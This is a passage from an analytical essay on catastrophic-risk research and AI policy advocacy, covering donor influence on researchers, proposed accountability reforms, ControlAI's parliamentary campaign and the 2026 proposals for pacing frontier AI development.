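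Some recent research also separates risk from ethics much as they suggest. In December 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated what might happen if AI helped many more science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This assumes about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the extra 0.85 percentage points). The estimate is very uncertain, but people can dispute it without first agreeing about the value of the far future.

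Later events fit less well with the claim that the field's outlook rules out stopping a technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Cremer and Kemp list among the field's institutions, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Their case for democracy is only partly convincing. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model to argue that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the ablest individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind this proves much less than people claim. Also, no assembly can include people who are not yet born, and today's citizens may give them less weight than the philosophers do.

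The complaint about values is harder to answer. A virologist's politics need not affect an estimate of how fast a disease spreads. But anyone who counts slower technological progress as a disaster, or accepts surveillance to prevent one, is making a choice for other people, and expertise in risk gives them no more right to make it than anyone else has.

### Did researchers fear their donors?

The reaction to *Democratising Risk* is the most direct evidence on whether dependence on donors discourages criticism. When the paper came out, Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important donors such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the two privately but did not want their names connected with the paper. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether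 the fear of offending donors was justified.

A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that Open Philanthropy was not funding CSER and so could hardly cut it off. That answers the worry about Kemp's employer, CSER, but not about Cremer's, FHI, which depended heavily on the foundation. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to find money for more criticism of the movement.

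This shows that some researchers were afraid of donors, but nobody has produced a case in which Open Philanthropy punished a critic. Such a case might never arise if fear kept researchers quiet. Researchers could say in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to publish. A foundation could also let outsiders compare how often it renews grants to its critics and to similar people who haven't criticised it.

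### Ways to make the groups answerable

Cremer responded to the offer of money with a list of reforms, *EA Structural Reforms*, written with comments from Kemp. Some were simple, such as naming every institution's funders on its website, reporting conflicts of interest in grants in detail, and protecting whistleblowers. Others would have shifted power by having each institution halve its reliance on the movement's money within five years, and by having experts and randomly chosen members decide together how to spend some of that money, starting with small trial funds. Cremer was less sure about other ideas, including a foundation to pay for investigations of the movement.

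Cremer later said that MacAskill's team had shown no interest in following up these proposals. After Bankman-Fried's collapse, *If EA community building could be net-negative, what follows?* described several of them as "obviously worth doing" and expressed surprise that the movement had not discussed them more. It conceded that shared control of funding would be more complicated. Opponents make a more basic objection, that the money belongs to the donors and the movement has no right to vote on it.

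Declaring interests is the easiest reform, and groups have partly adopted it. GovAI names its main donors, and *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI, discloses funding from the same foundation that funded FHI. These disclosures help readers allow for bias but don't reduce groups' dependence on their donors. GovAI's 2025 donor list suggests that the movement's money still dominates.

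Review by critics has had some useful results. More than 20 people commented on *Democratising Risk* before publication, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Cremer thought the best of these commenters had improved the paper. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and arrived at similar middle values. In 2022, organisers in effective altruism offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Such criticism can improve an argument, but it gives critics no say over what a group does next. Sam Hilton's reassessment examined the parliamentary group's claims more closely, but it was not independent.

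The small groups have published few records of their advice. In September 2025, GovAI held a meeting on Britain's AI partnerships under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. People speak more freely that way, but outsiders can't check who pressed for what.

The British government began releasing SAGE's minutes in May 2020. On 12 October it released minutes showing that SAGE had suggested a short lockdown three weeks earlier, and the leader of the opposition called for one the next day. Boris Johnson resisted until the end of the month, so publication did not force a quick decision, but it let voters see that ministers had gone against the advice. If GovAI or CSER published minutes, they would be less dramatic, but they would settle some of the arguments about who influenced a policy.

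Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. France brought together 150 randomly chosen people in 2019 and 2020 to propose climate policies. They agreed on 149 proposals, which supports Cremer and Kemp's view that ordinary people can take a distant danger seriously. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

Neither FHI nor GovAI is known to have put its recommendations to a citizens' assembly. The closest precedent is the citizens' board on genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which reached a sensible decision but considered only the question the city council had set. An assembly on catastrophic risk would also need someone to pay for it and choose its question. If a foundation did both, the foundation would keep much of the influence the assembly was meant to share.

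## Is expert advice lacking, or the political will to act on it?

A donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk can fund research, advice to officials, or campaigns that press politicians to act. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the next donation to reduce AI risk would do the most good if it funded campaigning. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this sort of work, and advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

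### The argument about political will

Segerie's case has three premises:

1. People already know how to remove much of the risk, but companies and governments aren't doing it.
2. They aren't doing it because most of the people who make, enforce and report on AI policy don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. Those people don't believe it because hardly anyone has discussed it with them.

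Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the greatest influence on policy worldwide have never seriously discussed catastrophic risk with anyone.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice from every rival would have scored 59 per cent. Companies could therefore do much better without new ideas, though they would still fall well short of SaferAI's standard. Segerie also concedes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, reliably do what people want.

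Another of Segerie's examples fits the second premise less well. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, but screening is still not compulsory. The government had evidently heard of the danger, so low priority explains the delay better than disbelief.

The estimate about policymakers rests mainly on Segerie's own meetings at international forums, where at least a third of the policymakers he met did not know that serious people were worried. Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in one. A reader then used an AI model to search them by meaning and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine discussed human extinction or disempowerment. Most of these submissions show what organisations chose to write, not what the most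 powerful officials have heard.

Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now, and at 7 per cent under a strong, well-enforced international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19 per cent, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84 to 58 per cent. These are one person's judgements about two very different worlds, and a donor can't use them to work out how much closer another hundred briefings would bring the agreement. Part of the reduction also comes from giving safety researchers more time.

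Some critics think campaigning could make things worse. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, fears that governments would lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that alarm without concrete proposals can feed an AI race, as critics of *Superintelligence* say happened with OpenAI. Segerie answers Ngo that campaigners now have specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice. The disagreement with Ball is mostly about the size of the risk, because people who think an AI takeover is about as likely as not will accept a clumsy law that people who think it very unlikely would reject.

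### Willing politicians without a plan

GovAI instead says that decision-makers lack information, a full picture of their options, and expert staff. Its director gives examples of missing information, such as whether AI currently makes any form of terrorism easier and how American and Chinese companies compare. Even an official who is very afraid of AI would need those answers to write a sensible rule. GovAI has an interest in this view too, since it would justify more of the research and training GovAI provides.

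Events in Britain give GovAI some support. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (October 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has met the same problem with individual politicians. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one of its advisers recalls a parliamentarian interrupting a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

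In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors have the political will to act but need a better definition of what to ban, which is hard to draft. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Current models beat the best people at some mental tasks, so someone would have to decide how many tasks a system must beat them at before the ban applies.

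### How far one event moves an audience

If the third premise is right, a first serious conversation should change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested something close to this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

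About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| What attendees said they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
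|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' results are mildly encouraging for Segerie. The experts may have changed their views less because they had already heard the arguments or because they found them less convincing, but ten people are too few to tell which.

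This is weak evidence about ministers, however. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote it, and people answered minutes after hearing him. Nobody checked whether their views lasted or whether they acted on them.

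Segerie doesn't expect much from single meetings either. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Segerie concludes that campaigners must repeat the message many times, through independent people.

The choice of message may also matter. A professional advocate who commented on Segerie's essay described a Social Change Lab trial, with about 3,500 participants, that tested which of eleven harms from AI made people willing to act. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

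### ControlAI in Parliament

Since late 2024, ControlAI has approached British parliamentarians, mostly without introductions, and asked them to sign a short statement that includes the word "extinction". It kept the word even though staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it.

By May 2026, ControlAI's team of about three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI when they met it went on to sign. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI.

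The statement is milder than the campaign. It reports that Nobel laureates and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules on the most powerful systems, so a Labour MP could sign it without asking for anything new.

lgonza compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find it among the fastest at collecting names. It gained about 94 a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. But the most successful campaign on the list, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, helped to win the Climate Change Act of 2008. It had a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI has shown that a small team can collect signatures quickly, which is a much easier task.

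Several things have followed in Parliament:

- The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence.
- In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.
- In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.
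- More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban. The government refused, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

All of this counts as attention, the first of the four levels of result. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In July the government answered a question about AI legislation by citing a bill on regulation for growth (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnham's warning on 30 November was much stronger (PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, and the summer's incidents had given him his own reasons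 to speak. The campaign may have made it safer for him to do so, since so many politicians had already spoken.

ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than its opponents. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### The letter and the pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) noted that the letter came out after a serious security incident at OpenAI. The incident may explain the letter's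 timing better than any campaign does.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this progress. They clearly believe in the danger, but they wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to set its pace. This is evidence against Segerie's first premise, at least for the most ambitious remedy.

Two sets of proposals followed in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading companies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Small research groups had published versions of several of these ideas years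 earlier:

| Proposal in November 2026 | Made by | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | Amodei | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with GovAI co-authors, favoured outside audits |
| Evaluators inside companies | Amodei | GovAI's 2025 papers on compliance reviews and regulatory supervision |
| Power to block risky training | Amodei | The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a pause in training |
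| Adequate safeguards before each step up in ability | Altman and Brockman | METR's scaling policies (2023) |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Amodei | None known |
| Measuring ability by how well a model predicts text | Altman and Brockman | None known; Pachocki suggested it |

The link to METR is the best documented. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted policies of the kind METR proposed in 2023, so their leaders had worked with the idea for three years. The only evidence for the other links is that the groups came first. By 2026 the EU's code already called for outside tests, and anyone worried about a model might think of blocking its training. Amodei had also co-written the *Malicious Use* report with researchers from FHI and CSER in 2018, so he was partly drawing on a discussion he had helped to start. Drafts of the proposals, or a list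 of the people the companies consulted, would be better evidence of influence.

These proposals also help test the argument about political will. Kaplan replied to OpenAI in December that its measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If two companies that both want limits can't agree on how to measure ability, more research would help. But Cappelletti reported that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even though Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were asking for it. Trump almost certainly knows about their warnings. Political will is missing there, and one more conversation probably wouldn't supply it.

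### Whether talk of extinction suits the companies

Sceptics have long distrusted such warnings, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful to investors, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals. Quartz described an essay on AI's dangers that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, for which companies could be held responsible today.

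The first complaint is reasonable about some proposals. A law that only the richest companies can afford to obey would protect them from competition, whatever their leaders' motives. But the complaint fits Sobel's and Sanders's bills poorly, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building what they are racing to build. The warnings also didn't begin with the companies, since Bostrom was writing about extinction before any of today's leading AI developers existed.

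Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested directly whether existential risk distracts people from present harms, in three survey experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not measure how ministers spend their time or donors their money, both of which are limited. When the EU code's drafters shortened their list of compulsory risks, they removed discrimination but kept loss of control. The critics are therefore probably wrong about the public, but they may be right about small bodies that have to choose between risks.

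### How a funder could tell what is scarce

A new rule needs both political support and a workable proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of political support is 10 per cent, the chance of a workable proposal is 80 per cent, and the two are independent. The chance of getting a good rule is then 8 per cent. Raising the chance of political support by ten points doubles that to 16 per cent, while raising the chance of a workable proposal by ten points increases it only to 9 per cent. If the two chances were swapped, a ten-point gain from research on the proposal would help more.

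Segerie instead points to staff numbers. By one advocate's estimate, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. But a ratio can't show which kind of work is scarce unless someone knows the right ratio.

It would be more useful to look at where particular proposals got stuck. California's legislators removed a finished clause on outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Campaigning might have saved it, but another paper on audits probably wouldn't have. When politicians who want to act keep asking for definitions and tests, as in the dispute over measuring AI's abilities, research is scarcer than political will. When a law exists but the office enforcing it has nobody who understands the models, funders should pay for advisers and secondments. Training more people will help only if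 such offices have jobs for them, and the 18,000 applications to GovAI's fellowships suggest that a lack of willing people is not the main problem.

ControlAI could also measure what its briefings achieve by running an experiment like the one with Brazilian mayors. It could randomly choose which of the parliamentarians it has not yet met to approach first, then compare their speeches, questions and votes with those of the others six months later.

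A second experiment could test whether politicians who are already convinced lack proposals. ControlAI could offer ready-made amendments to a random half of its 125 supporters and count how many in each half propose one. With about 62 people in each half, the experiment would probably detect a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, but not a rise from 10 to 15. A large difference would indicate that these politicians had the will to act but lacked proposals.
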